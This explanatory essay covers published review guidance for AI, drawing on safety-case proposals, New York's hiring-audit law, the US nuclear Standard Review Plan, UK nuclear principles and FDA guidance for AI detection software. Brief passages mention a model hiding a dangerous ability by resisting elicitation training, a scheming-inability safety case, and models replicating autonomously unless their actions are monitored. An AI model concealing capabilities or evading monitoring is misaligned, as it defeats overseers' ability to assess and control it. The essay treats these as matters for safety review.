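# Published Review Guidance for Specific Types of AI System

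## What review guidance is and why it has been proposed for AI

Review guidance is a public document in which the people who judge a system's safety set out what they will examine, what evidence they expect and how they reach a finding. Nuclear regulators publish such guidance. British inspectors use the Safety Assessment Principles, and American reviewers use a Standard Review Plan that covers an application topic by topic. Since 2024 researchers have proposed something similar for AI, in the hope that developers would know before a review what the reviewer will want to see, and that two reviewers would reach the same finding more often. Whether regulators or developers should publish such guidance for particular types of AI system is still an open question.

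Two government agencies reviewed the same bias audits in New York City and reached different results. The city's Local Law 144 requires employers who screen candidates with automated tools to obtain a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and post a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the world's first law to mandate published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 of the posted audits and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's office, which was auditing the department, reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The 17 concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, data and methods, and public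 posting, according to the consultants Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Nobody has settled which office was right. The department denies that there is evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to investigate all the potential violations. It had a written procedure, an "Enforcement Workbook", but its reviewers did not use it, and the Comptroller named this as one cause of the poor reviews. The episode therefore doesn't test whether written criteria work, but it does show how much two public bodies can disagree when at least one of them judges without using any.

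It is easier to see where such a split comes from with a single system. Suppose a developer gives the same file on one chatbot to two evaluators. (An evaluator is whoever judges the evidence: a regulator's staff, an auditor, a government institute or a reviewer inside a company.) The developer claims that the model cannot help terrorists build a biological weapon, because it answers fewer than half of a set of questions on the subject correctly. One evaluator accepts the claim and the other rejects it. They could have parted in any of these places:

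| Disagreement | First evaluator | Second evaluator | Could a written criterion settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Examines the model alone | Includes software that users may attach to the model | Yes, by drawing the system's boundary |
| Evidence required | Accepts a test of the model as released | Wants a second test after further training on worked answers | Yes, by listing the tests |
| Threshold | Passes any score under 50% | Wants a score far below the danger level | Yes, by fixing the margin |
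| Weight of novel evidence | Believes that further training would expose a hidden ability | Doubts it | Not while the science is unsettled |

The biological-weapons test comes from *Safety Cases*, in which Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) also explain why it is hard to fix the weight of the evidence in advance. Further training could fail to expose an ability because the worked answers are too few or do not show the route the model would use, because the optimisation fails, or because a sufficiently advanced model resists the training. They add that researchers do not understand the method's assumptions well. If a guideline required both evaluators to treat the method as sufficient, they would agree but could both be wrong.

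Thresholds are also a problem in practice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewers had to define "severe harm" themselves before they could review the developer's argument.

Assessors who share a rubric can still disagree. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used one to score the same 30 instances of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave identical scores in 60% of cases and came within one level of each other in 96.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.58 or 0.73 depending on how heavily the calculation penalises large gaps. The assessors mostly disagreed where a developer had described a control in its documentation but offered nothing to inspect. For example, a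 document might describe vulnerability scanning that no automated check enforced. After discussion, they gave ambiguous cases the lower score, a rule that could be added to the rubric. The sample is small, and the figures do not show how much the rubric improved agreement.

### Guidance, law, standards and tests

Acceptance criteria are the conditions under which a reviewer will find the evidence on a topic sufficient. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a numerical objective that could serve as one, under which risk is unacceptable if a system has a probability of at least one in ten million (10⁻⁷) per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. A threshold like this defines what the developer has to show, but the evaluator must still decide whether the evidence is sufficient to show it.

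Much of the AI literature on review concerns the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Buhl and colleagues divide it into four components: the scope where the argument holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. The developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator receives it. Clymer and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an argument that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period of deployment falls below a threshold such as 0.1%. The developer's claim about the chatbot is an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm.

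Both papers focus mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Which models count as frontier therefore changes as the field advances. A system class is a group of AI systems similar enough in function, use and hazards for evaluators to review them against the same expectations. Hiring tools, for example, might form one class.

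Local Law 144 illustrates how review guidance differs from the documents around it. The law requires an audit and sets penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The department's rules, which are also binding, define which tools the law covers. The bias audit is a test that calculates how often a tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how it scores them, and derives "impact ratios" from the results. The workbook covers how the department's staff should judge what employers have posted. Such a procedure becomes review guidance when the agency publishes it. Employers can then learn from it what the department will look for, but it cannot add to their legal duties.

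The bodies that write technical standards usually make no finding about any particular system, but reviewers may draw on the standards. The interviews in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) suggest that many checklists for reviewing safety cases started from a recognised standard, such as UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles, while others were internal to one organisation. One practitioner said that "reviewers review against different checklists". A published standard therefore does not guarantee a common method of review, because each organisation may turn it into a different checklist or ignore it.

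### From soft guidelines to hard standards

In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues complained that several proposals called on AI developers to provide evidence of safety without specifying what that evidence should be. One group of researchers had asked for evidence "informed by evaluations of dangerous capabilities and controllability", and a California bill had asked for a "positive safety determination". A developer could not tell from either phrase which tests to run or what results would be good enough.

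Clymer and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy, in which regulators would first publish soft guidelines on how they will assess safety cases, much as the UK's nuclear regulator does with its Safety Assessment Principles. They argue that this would give developers and regulators a shared understanding of what evidence is sufficient, prepare regulators before any safety cases arrived, and mean that outside experts could help work out what counts as acceptable evidence. Their only support for the proposal is precedent in other industries, and they offer no measurements comparing reviews with and without guidelines.

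The first-stage guidelines for judging a whole safety case "may lack objectivity", so in the second stage Clymer and colleagues want regulators to turn them into hard standards "to the greatest extent possible". A hard standard is a requirement with a clear pass or fail. Their example is an aviation standard that allows an aircraft's navigation system to miscalculate its position by no more than 10 nautical miles and specifies how reliably the system must stay within that limit. An evaluator who has the error measurements only has to check whether the errors stay within 10 miles as often as required, and doesn't have to judge whether the system is accurate enough in general.

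Clymer and colleagues also want each hard standard to come with the safety argument that justifies it. They illustrate this with a commitment that the AI company Anthropic had made in 2023, to take specific measures to secure a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) if the model could survive and replicate on the internet. The argument they put behind it runs:

*If the system cannot replicate autonomously, or if its weights are secure and its actions on the developer's servers are sufficiently well monitored, then it is likely safe.*

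The commitment, as they summarise it, leaves out the monitoring that the argument requires. A model that can replicate would satisfy the commitment if its weights were secure, even if nobody monitored its actions. The argument gives no reason to think such a model safe, but a reviewer who had only the hard standard would pass it. This seems to me the best reason for writing the guidelines first, since the reasoning in them shows what a pass/fail rule has left out.

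Buhl and colleagues are warier of early rules. They point out that rules can go out of date and lock in poor practice, and that developers have little incentive to do more than a rule requires. They think frontier AI changes too fast, and experts understand it too poorly, for regulators to rely mainly on specific rules. But they too allow for a move towards rules. Regulators could write precise rules for the better-understood risks, and once the frontier has moved past a given level of capability, they could replace safety cases with rules for that level. The two papers differ mainly over how soon a regulator will know enough to write a good rule.

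Buhl and colleagues also suggest that publishing guidance on how a regulator reviews safety cases would help outsiders judge the regulator's work. Anyone can read a rule and ask whether the regulator applied it. Outsiders struggle to tell whether a safety case was reviewed well, because the case may be long, technical and partly secret, and the outcome depends heavily on the regulator's own judgement. They suggest that a regulator could also help by explaining individual decisions or submitting to audits. In the New York episode, the Comptroller could fault the department for skipping its workbook because the department had one.

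They also suggest that regulators might publish the standard arguments they find acceptable or preferable, while leaving developers free to use others. And they call for consensus on the "bar" that a safety case must meet, partly so that reviewers can assess cases consistently. Regulators may want to wait until expectations are clearer before using safety cases, but developers should start writing them now because the method will improve with practice. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge another reason for caution, which is that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in industries that have used them for decades, though most practitioners consider them effective. Guidance can make the review of safety cases more orderly, but it can't fix a flaw in the method itself.

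### Whether "AI agents" are a definite enough object

When Clymer presented the report online, a researcher who had published on safety cases objected to its complaint about vague requirements. The researcher argued that a safety case is specific to one system and its hazards. Engineers find those hazards by analysing the system, for instance with a hazard and operability study, which examines the ways a process could depart from its design. Since hazards differ between AI systems, the researcher said, nobody should expect to list the requirements in advance.

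Clymer replied that other industries nevertheless have fairly detailed guidelines for assessing safety cases and analysing hazards. He cited the UK's nuclear principles and said he knew of nothing comparable for the risks of advanced AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The objector distinguished a technology in the abstract, such as nuclear fission or large language models, from a technology deployed to do something, such as fission in a power plant or a language model in customer service. Safety cases almost always concern deployed technology, and so do the nuclear principles. On this view, it is unsurprising that there is no document for AI agents in general but there are many narrower ones. A search of the International Organization for Standardization's website for "artificial intelligence" returned 73 standards. Clymer accepted the distinction.

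The objector also complained that the report left out a large literature on safety cases for drones and autonomous vehicles, and Clymer conceded that he should have covered it. Two years later, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) made a similar but broader criticism, finding "significant limitations" in how AI alignment researchers had drawn on established safety assurance.

The distinction seriously weakens the idea of one guideline for all AI agents, but it weakens the rest of the proposal less. Clymer and colleagues already define a safety case by reference to a specific setting, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise ties it to "a particular training or deployment context". A general-purpose model on open release is harder to handle because its setting is whatever millions of users decide to do with it. Buhl and colleagues count such widespread deployment as an operational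 context, but acknowledge that nobody can assess every risk scenario in it individually. One of their suggestions is to write safety cases for specific applications instead of general release. Another option is to group models by hazard. A category such as "general-purpose models that might help someone build a biological weapon" covers many uses, but it still gives reviewers a specific harm to ask about and a specific set of tests to debate.

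What the guidance can contain depends on the class of system it covers. If a publisher puts hiring tools, coding assistants and customer-service chatbots in one class, the only criteria that fit all of them will be as vague as "adequate testing", which two evaluators can interpret very differently. A very narrow class allows exact criteria, but a product may soon change enough to fall outside it.

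The boundary also determines who is subject to review. New York's rules cover a hiring tool if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. An employer who gives the tool's score the same weight as an interview, and never lets it overrule anything, is not covered, even if a competitor using identical software is. DLA Piper calls coverage highly fact-specific. Two evaluators could agree on every acceptance criterion and still disagree about whether a tool requires review.

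### Publisher, consistency and revision

Any review guidance for AI can be judged by who publishes it, whether it makes reviews more consistent, and how the publisher revises it.

The force of review guidance depends on who publishes it. A regulator can grant or deny a permit or impose a fine based on its findings, while researchers can only recommend. Outsiders can hold a developer to the criteria it publishes for its own reviewers, but the developer decides how strict those criteria are. Clymer and colleagues allow either a regulatory body or an industry committee to act as the evaluator.

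Consistency can in principle be measured by giving several evaluators the same evidence, with and without the guidance, and comparing their findings. But agreement alone is a poor goal. Evaluators will agree more often on whether a document exists than on whether the system is safe, so a publisher could increase agreement simply by limiting the guidance to easier questions.

Buhl and colleagues expect that regulators will develop standards iteratively and need to update them. A publisher can prepare by naming revision triggers, which are events or dates fixed in advance that oblige it to re-examine the guidance. Buhl and colleagues propose such triggers for safety cases themselves, including regular intervals and the discovery of a new jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The same triggers could prompt a review of the criteria. Ease of revision may also depend on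 the type of document. When a working group at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered guidance on AI in the nuclear sector, it discussed nine options, including, in order of increasing complexity, a desk guide, interim staff guidance and a full regulatory guide. A desk guide is presumably quicker to rewrite when a test stops working, but a developer planning years ahead has less reason to rely on it.

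## The US nuclear regulator's Standard Review Plan

To build or run a nuclear power plant in the United States, a company must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and explains why it will not put the public at undue risk. NRC engineers review the report using the Standard Review Plan, which gives them a procedure and acceptance criteria for each topic. The NRC issued the first version in 1975. The current version, *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* (NUREG-0800), has 19 chapters, which run from site characteristics to severe accidents.

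### Why the NRC issued the plan

The NRC took over from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. Its staff already had years of experience setting safety requirements and applying them to particular designs, and the plan put that experience in writing. An internal letter of August 1975 made the plan a routine tool for reviewers and described it as the result of "hundreds of conscious choices made by the staff and by the nuclear industry". Reviewers could now look up how colleagues had settled a problem instead of working out a new and perhaps different answer.

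The introduction to the 1996 draft revision of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* gives the plan's principal purpose as "to assure the quality and uniformity of staff safety reviews". The NRC also wanted to make information about regulation widely available and to help the public and the industry understand how it reviews a plant, and it kept both aims in later versions. Neither the 1996 introduction nor the 2018 one reports measuring how uniform the reviews became, so the plan's long use does not by itself show that it achieved its main purpose.

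The NRC extensively revised the plan and reissued it as NUREG-0800 in July 1981. The staff identified the legal requirements behind each review topic more completely and described more fully how a reviewer decides that an applicant has met them. They also added new regulatory positions, including those that followed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

In 1991 the NRC began a second revision programme, this time to prepare the plan for future reactor designs. The staff wanted to incorporate the regulatory guidance and operating experience accumulated since 1981, and lessons from reviewing the first of the newer designs. In 1996 the programme produced a draft revision of the whole plan, which the NRC never approved.

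### One review, step by step

The 1996 draft divides each section of the plan into six parts: areas of review, acceptance criteria, review procedures, evaluation findings, implementation and references. Chapter 7, for example, covers instrumentation and controls, including the equipment that automatically shuts a reactor down when, say, the pressure climbs too high. Suppose an applicant proposes a new digital version of this equipment.

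The areas of review define what the reviewer will examine, including systems, components, analyses and data, and which part of the NRC leads the review and which others contribute. The applicant must supply the material in a report whose section numbers generally match the plan's, so the reviewer can find it. Before starting, the reviewer and the head of the technical branch agree on how broad and deep the review will be. Instrumentation affects so much of the plant that the reviewer may need to call a meeting with specialists in other subjects. According to the introduction to the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2018), another draft, coordination helps staff avoid sending an applicant duplicate or conflicting questions.

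The acceptance criteria come next. They start from the regulations, which make the engineering standard IEEE 603 legally binding for protection systems. More specific criteria describe solutions that the staff have accepted before. For example, a criterion might require the shutdown system to work after any single component fails. The reviewer uses the criteria to decide what the evidence has to show. The applicant compares its design with the criteria, lists every difference and explains how its alternative still satisfies the underlying regulation.

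In the 1996 draft, this part also includes a technical rationale, which gives the safety reason for applying a requirement to the system under review. The rationale matters when a design is new. For example, a digital system with two separate sets of wiring appears to pass if the reviewer knows only that the staff have accepted two sets before. Knowing that the second set is there so the system can survive a single failure, the reviewer will also ask whether both sets depend on the same software.

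The review procedures set out the reviewer's checks, usually step by step. For the digital system, the reviewer might trace the signal from a pressure sensor to the shutdown mechanism and look for a point where one fault would block it. If the report leaves a gap, the reviewer sends a request for additional information, and the applicant answers it or changes the design. The reviewer doesn't have to carry out every step, because the NRC allows its staff to concentrate on particular aspects, or to rely on an earlier review if the design is the same in all material respects.

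The evaluation findings describe the kind of conclusion the reviewer needs to reach. The staff publish their conclusions in a safety evaluation report, where they also state which parts of the review they emphasised and what the applicant still has to resolve. They identify where the design deviates from the plan's criteria and explain why they accept the deviations, so an outsider who disagrees with the result can examine their reasons.

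The last two parts, implementation and references, are short. Under implementation, the NRC tells applicants how it plans to use the section and to whom the section applies, and applicants check which version governs their case. The references list the documents the review is based on, so the NRC and applicants can work from the same ones. The 2018 draft keeps most of this format but adds separate headings for the division of responsibilities and the links between sections.

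### Optional guidance and the cost of departing from it

The plan is not law, and the NRC states in a notice on it that "compliance with it is not required". The NRC describes the acceptance criteria as one acceptable way to meet the regulations, but not necessarily the only one.

A separate regulation nevertheless requires applicants for light-water reactors, the common type that uses ordinary water as its coolant, to evaluate their plants against the plan. The NRC's commissioners approved this rule, now 10 CFR 50.34(h), in March 1982, less than a year after NUREG-0800 appeared. An applicant may depart from the plan's acceptance criteria, but must identify all differences in design features, analytical techniques and procedural measures, and show how each alternative complies with the regulations.

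The rule also specifies that a new application is compared with the version in effect six months before the NRC dockets it (formally accepts it for review). Applicants therefore do not have to redo the comparison if the NRC changes a section in the last few months before docketing.

In its 1996 draft, the NRC warned that applicants who choose another approach "must expect longer review times and more extensive questioning". It reasoned that the staff had spent substantial time developing the existing criteria and might need a corresponding amount of time to assess something new. To spare individual applicants the delay, it offered to consider new approaches on a generic basis, apart from any particular application.

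A company with money tied up in a construction project has good reason to avoid a longer review. It may choose a system the regulator's staff already know how to approve, even if an unfamiliar one is safer. Optional guidance could therefore become nearly binding without a change in the law.

There is some evidence that the NRC accepts departures from its guidance. In October 2026 its staff completed the review of a construction permit application for four gas-cooled reactors in Texas. According to the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026), the application generally conformed to the applicable guidance "with acceptable variances", and the staff recommended that the commissioners make the safety findings needed for the permit. But that guidance was for reactors that aren't cooled by ordinary water, so the case is better evidence of the NRC's general willingness to accept variances than of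 how it treats departures from NUREG-0800.

A proper test would measure how often applicants depart from the criteria and how much longer their reviews take. The NRC gave no figures for either in its warning. Judging by what it has published, the plan sets a default rather than a "binding" requirement. An applicant who departs from it has to do more paperwork and probably faces a longer review.

The plan restricts the NRC's own staff more directly. They may use engineering judgement to decide how much of a section to apply, but only with management approval. The introduction to the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2014), written for small reactors, adds that they must document the scope and depth of the review in the safety evaluation report. Two reviewers could still emphasise different things, but a manager or later reader could see the difference.

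### How the plan is revised, and where it fell behind

The NRC revises the plan one section at a time, so neighbouring sections may have different revision numbers and dates, which appear in the lower corner of each page. The staff can therefore correct the section on fire protection without reopening the one on instrumentation. But an applicant has to check the date of every section, and sections that depend on one another may reflect the knowledge of different periods.

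The NRC's 1996 draft proposed a way to keep the plan current between revisions. Each year the NRC would publish a list of additional issues for reviewers to consider, and the plan in force would consist of the printed text plus the list. Applicants would learn of a new concern before the staff had finished writing criteria for it. The NRC never approved the draft, so this system didn't take effect as part of the plan. The rules for some newer types of licence use a similar idea, requiring applicants to address the relevant unresolved safety issues in a separate NRC catalogue, again using the version from up to six months before docketing.

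The staff went on using the acceptance criteria and procedures in the rest of the 1996 draft, as long as the changes were based on regulations or guidance that the NRC had approved by other means. Where they had no other guidance, they also used entirely new sections as their main guide, such as Section 14.3, which covers the inspections and tests that show whether a finished plant matches its approved design. Applicants did not have to compare their plants with these new sections, even though reviewers were using them.

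The NRC completed its next full revision in March 2007, almost 26 years after the July 1981 revision. It did so because the commissioners had told the staff in 2005 to get the guidance ready for a new generation of reviewers and an expected round of applications. Among other changes, the staff stopped naming the NRC branch responsible for each review and assigned the work by function instead. They kept the list of responsible offices in a separate document so that reorganising the NRC would no longer make the plan out of date.

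In 2012 the NRC issued four combined licences, which authorise a company to build and operate a plant. Its Office of New Reactors then reviewed the process and recommended updating the plan every year. By 2018 the commissioners had settled on a ten-year cycle. Staff still revised individual sections in the meantime and added guidance on subjects including cyber security, aircraft impacts and electrical faults.

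The NRC does not revise all its guidance so slowly. The NRC's *Summary of Regulatory Guidance Update Frequency*, an undated table that cites documents from as late as July 2019, gives these intervals:

| Type of guidance | Number in use | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Review Plan for power reactors (NUREG-0800) | About 250 sections | Update every 10 years |
| Regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the rules | 356 | Review at least every 10 years |
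| Other review plans, for example on spent fuel and decommissioning | 14 to 16 | None fixed |
| Interim staff guidance | 103 | None fixed |
| Baseline inspection procedures for operating reactors | Part of a set of 467 inspection procedures | Assessment every 2 years |

The basic inspection procedures for running plants are thus reassessed five times as often as the review guidance for new plants is due for an update. A ten-year interval may suit pipes and concrete, where methods change slowly, but it suits digital instrumentation less well. The regulations behind the review can also lag, and criteria based on them cannot be fully updated until the regulations are. IEEE 603 has a 2018 edition, but in 2026 the NRC was still working on a rule to adopt it. A timeline published that September by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gave 30 October 2026 as the date for the final rule.

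### Reactors the plan was not written for

The plan's criteria assume a large light-water reactor. In 1996 the NRC expected its staff to adapt them to other types "where applicable", which gives a reviewer little help in deciding which criteria apply. A gas-cooled reactor, for instance, does not need a criterion about the chemistry of cooling water, but the reason for the criterion may still matter, because the gas must not damage the pipes either.

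The NRC developed a more orderly method for small modular reactors, which generate up to 300 megawatts of electricity per module. In 2010 the commissioners told the staff to develop a separate review plan for each design and to concentrate on the equipment that matters most to safety. The resulting design-specific review standard includes a table that sorts the sections of the main plan into those the reviewer can use as they are, those that need minor changes, those the staff have replaced and those that do not apply. Reviewers and applicants can both use it to see which of the old expectations still apply.

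An applicant can get such a standard only by working with the NRC before applying. This early work is voluntary, and the staff use the ordinary plan to review applicants who decline it. An applicant who takes part may compare its design with the new standard instead of the main plan, or with the latest public draft if the final version isn't ready. The NRC also recognises that its general design criteria, the minimum requirements in its regulations, may not cover every feature of a new reactor. It warns that applicants must still consider anything the criteria omit.

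The 2014 version of this method covers only small reactors that use ordinary water. For other designs, the NRC relies partly on interim staff guidance, which it issues to clarify a review plan or address issues the plan doesn't cover. In September 2026, the NRC's *Documents for Comment* listed a new draft on whether materials are compatible with the coolants and conditions in non-light-water reactors. Interim guidance lets the NRC avoid rewriting the whole plan for each new technology, but an applicant with an unusual design has to piece together the NRC's expectations from several documents.

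### The overhaul ordered in 2025

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the agency had nine months to propose the changes and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to issue final rules and guidance. The order also calls for fixed deadlines on licensing decisions, including 18 months for permission to build and operate a new reactor, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

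The order covers all NRC guidance, including the Standard Review Plan, but there is little sign that it has changed the plan's text. In early October 2026, the NRC was taking comments on drafts of four other staff publications, on subjects such as the examination of reactor operators and the reporting of events, but not on any section of the plan. It had also drafted *Environmental Review Guidance for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Actions* (2026) that summer. The NRC could still have changed a section of the plan earlier, or without a comment period at that time.

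The NRC has moved faster on the rules. In July 2026 it published *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a 553-page proposed rule that it estimates would save the industry and itself $1.86 billion before discounting. The proposal would remove what the NRC considers overly prescriptive wording from the requirements for construction permit applications. It would also let applicants depart from the general design criteria without asking for an exemption, and propose their own acceptance criteria, based on risk or performance, in place of prescriptive requirements in the regulations.

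These changes would affect the plan even if the NRC didn't revise it. Many of the plan's criteria interpret the regulations. If an applicant may replace a regulatory requirement with its own criterion, the reviewer can no longer rely on the section that explains how to meet that requirement. The NRC's outline of the main changes does not include ending the duty to identify and justify differences from the plan, but that duty would become harder to interpret if more of the underlying requirements became optional.

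NRC officials said in March 2026 that the new rules were on target for the November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By July the schedule for the largest rule had slipped. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters he expected the commissioners to review the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

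Other parts of the overhaul arrived in time. The NRC issued a final rule on hearings in disputed licensing cases on 3 November, according to the National Law Review's *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Final Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2026). It also adopted a rule that lets applicants draw on earlier government approvals of demonstration reactors, which it called the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. The NRC received nearly 140 separate comments on that rule, some from critics who feared that the change would weaken independent review. It replied that it would still evaluate each commercial project itself, and it added text confirming that applicants must meet the same safety requirements as before, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

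The guidance accompanying this rule shows how quickly the NRC can publish advice to reviewers and applicants when it has to. The NRC released a draft on 17 April 2026, received 56 comment submissions and put the final version into effect on 23 November, about seven months after the draft (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI*, 2026). But this was voluntary interim guidance for one route to a licence, and rewriting 250 interdependent sections would be a much larger job for the staff.

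They would also have fewer experienced people to do it. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. A written plan helps inexperienced reviewers more than experienced ones because it preserves some of what earlier staff knew. However, the NRC also relies on reviewers' engineering judgement to decide which parts of the plan matter for a given design, and that judgement is hardest to replace when both the rules and the reactors are new.

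### The British alternative

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors a different kind of document, the Safety Assessment Principles, which Clymer and colleagues cite as a precedent for AI. The principles mostly set goals for a plant's safety and leave the operator to show how it meets them. For example, an inspector assessing the shutdown system would start from the principle that no single random failure should prevent a safety function. The American reviewer has much the same aim, but would go on to compare the design with solutions that the NRC has accepted before. The British inspector would instead judge the argument in the operator's safety case, with help from more detailed technical guides and established good practice.

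The law behind the principles is also more open-ended. British operators must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", meaning they must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble required is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The principles add numerical targets in pairs. One pair covers the annual risk that accidents at a site will kill any given person outside it, with an upper level of one in 10,000 and a lower level of one in a million. A new plant should at least meet the upper level. Inspectors need not press for further improvements once the risk is below the lower level, but the operator must still do whatever is reasonably practicable.

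Goals of this kind are easier to apply to an unfamiliar reactor because they rely on fewer assumptions about its design, but they give an operator less certainty in advance. An American applicant that follows the acceptance criteria has good reason to expect approval on that topic. A British applicant must persuade an inspector that it has done enough, and two inspectors may differ over what is reasonably practicable. The American plan reduces the risk of such disagreement for familiar designs, but only if the staff keep hundreds of detailed sections up to date.

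## US guidance for AI medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the United States. Like the NRC, it publishes guidance on the evidence it expects, but some of its documents cover a single type of product, such as software that marks possible tumours on a scan. By September 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive.

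### Classes, product codes and special controls

The FDA puts each type of device in class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) or class III (high risk), and the class largely determines the route to market. The maker of a class III device usually needs premarket approval and must provide its own evidence that the device is safe and effective. For most class II devices, the maker files a premarket notification, or 510(k), to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. If a new product of low or moderate risk has no predicate, its maker can ask for a De Novo classification, which creates a device type that later products can use for comparison.

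A regulation describes each device type, and three-letter product codes divide the types further. For instance, detection software has the code NWE for colon CT scans, OEB for lung CT scans, and OMJ for chest X-rays. The FDA creates new codes as new products appear.

The FDA can also attach legally binding "special controls" to a class II device type. It did so in 2020 when it moved several types of software into class II, including software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, and lung nodules or tooth decay on X-rays. The maker must test the software and show that clinicians perform better with it than without it. The test must include enough cases from each important patient group to estimate performance in that group.

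Guidance can then explain how to meet such a requirement. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) puts binding requirements in italics so readers can tell them from the recommendations around them. As with the NRC's plan, a company may use another method if it satisfies the law.

### The guidance on detection software

Detection software draws a clinician's attention to parts of an image that may show something abnormal. The FDA's guidance on it, first issued in July 2012 and last revised in September 2022, consists of two documents. *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) covers the application as a whole, and *Clinical Performance Assessment* covers studies of clinicians using the software.

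The FDA keeps the scope narrow, including programs that detect liver lesions but not programs that outline the liver. It also excludes programs that estimate whether a nodule is malignant and programs that pick out normal scans no clinician needs to read. Evidence that is sufficient for a detection program would not be sufficient for one that rules out scans, because a clinician can recheck a doubtful mark but nobody rechecks a scan the software has ruled out.

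When a company wants to sell a program that marks nodules on lung CT scans, the FDA asks it to describe who will use the program, on which patients and with which scanners, and what happens to a patient if the program misses a nodule or marks something harmless. The company also describes each stage of the algorithm, how it trained the program and where the images came from. The reviewer uses this description to compare the program with its predicate and to judge whether the test images resemble scans of the intended patients.

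The company must also explain how it established which scans really contain nodules. It may rely on biopsies, follow-up scans or specialists' opinions, and if the specialists disagreed, it has to say how it combined their answers. It then needs a rule for when a mark counts as a hit. It could count any mark whose centre lies inside the nodule, or require the mark and the nodule to overlap by a certain proportion. Because a looser rule makes the same program look better, the FDA wants the company to justify its rule, fix it before the test and report how the results change with the threshold.

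In the standalone test, the company runs the program without a clinician, on images it did not use in development. It reports the program's sensitivity, which is the proportion of real nodules it marks, and the average number of false marks per scan. A program can often find more nodules if it also makes more false marks, so the FDA also asks for a curve that plots sensitivity against false marks per scan. The company breaks the results down by nodule size, scanner and other relevant factors, because a good average can hide poor performance on small nodules.

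A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse, because developers may gradually fit the program to its images even if they never train on them. The FDA therefore discourages reuse. A company that does reuse images should draw them at random from a growing collection, limit how often it uses each one and log every access. It should also prevent developers from seeing results for individual cases.

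A reader study measures whether the software helps clinicians. Several clinicians usually read the same scans with and without it. If the software shows its marks from the start, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between the two readings so that clinicians do not remember the scans. If the software is meant as a second look, they can read each scan unaided and then see the marks immediately. But a clinician who expects help may be less thorough on the first reading, which would exaggerate the software's benefit. To address this, the FDA suggests withholding the marks for a random selection of scans and telling the clinician only after the first reading whether the marks will be shown.

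The FDA lets companies include a higher proportion of diseased patients than a hospital would normally see, since a study with few nodules would need a very large number of scans. But it warns that this distorts some results. Suppose clinicians using the software correctly identify 90% of patients with nodules and 90% of patients without them. Then 90% of positive findings are correct if half the patients have nodules, but only about 8% are if one patient in 100 does. A reviewer who overlooked this could greatly overestimate how often positive findings would be correct in practice.

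Reader studies take time, so companies want to know when they can skip one. The FDA answers this mainly by comparing the new program with its predicate, which is often an older version of the same product:

| Result for the new version | New reader study? |
|---|---|
| Finds more nodules on the same images, with no more false marks, and its marks are reasonably consistent with the old version's | Probably not |
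| Performs worse than the old version on its own | Yes |
| Makes marks in substantially different places, in a way that raises clinical concerns | Yes |
| The company cannot test both versions on the same images | Probably |

The FDA sets no minimum sensitivity in either document. Reviewers can check objectively whether the company fixed its scoring rule in advance or tested both versions on the same images, but they must judge whether two sets of marks are "reasonably consistent" and which differences raise clinical concerns. The FDA encourages companies to submit their study plans for comment before starting a study, to reduce the risk of a late disagreement.

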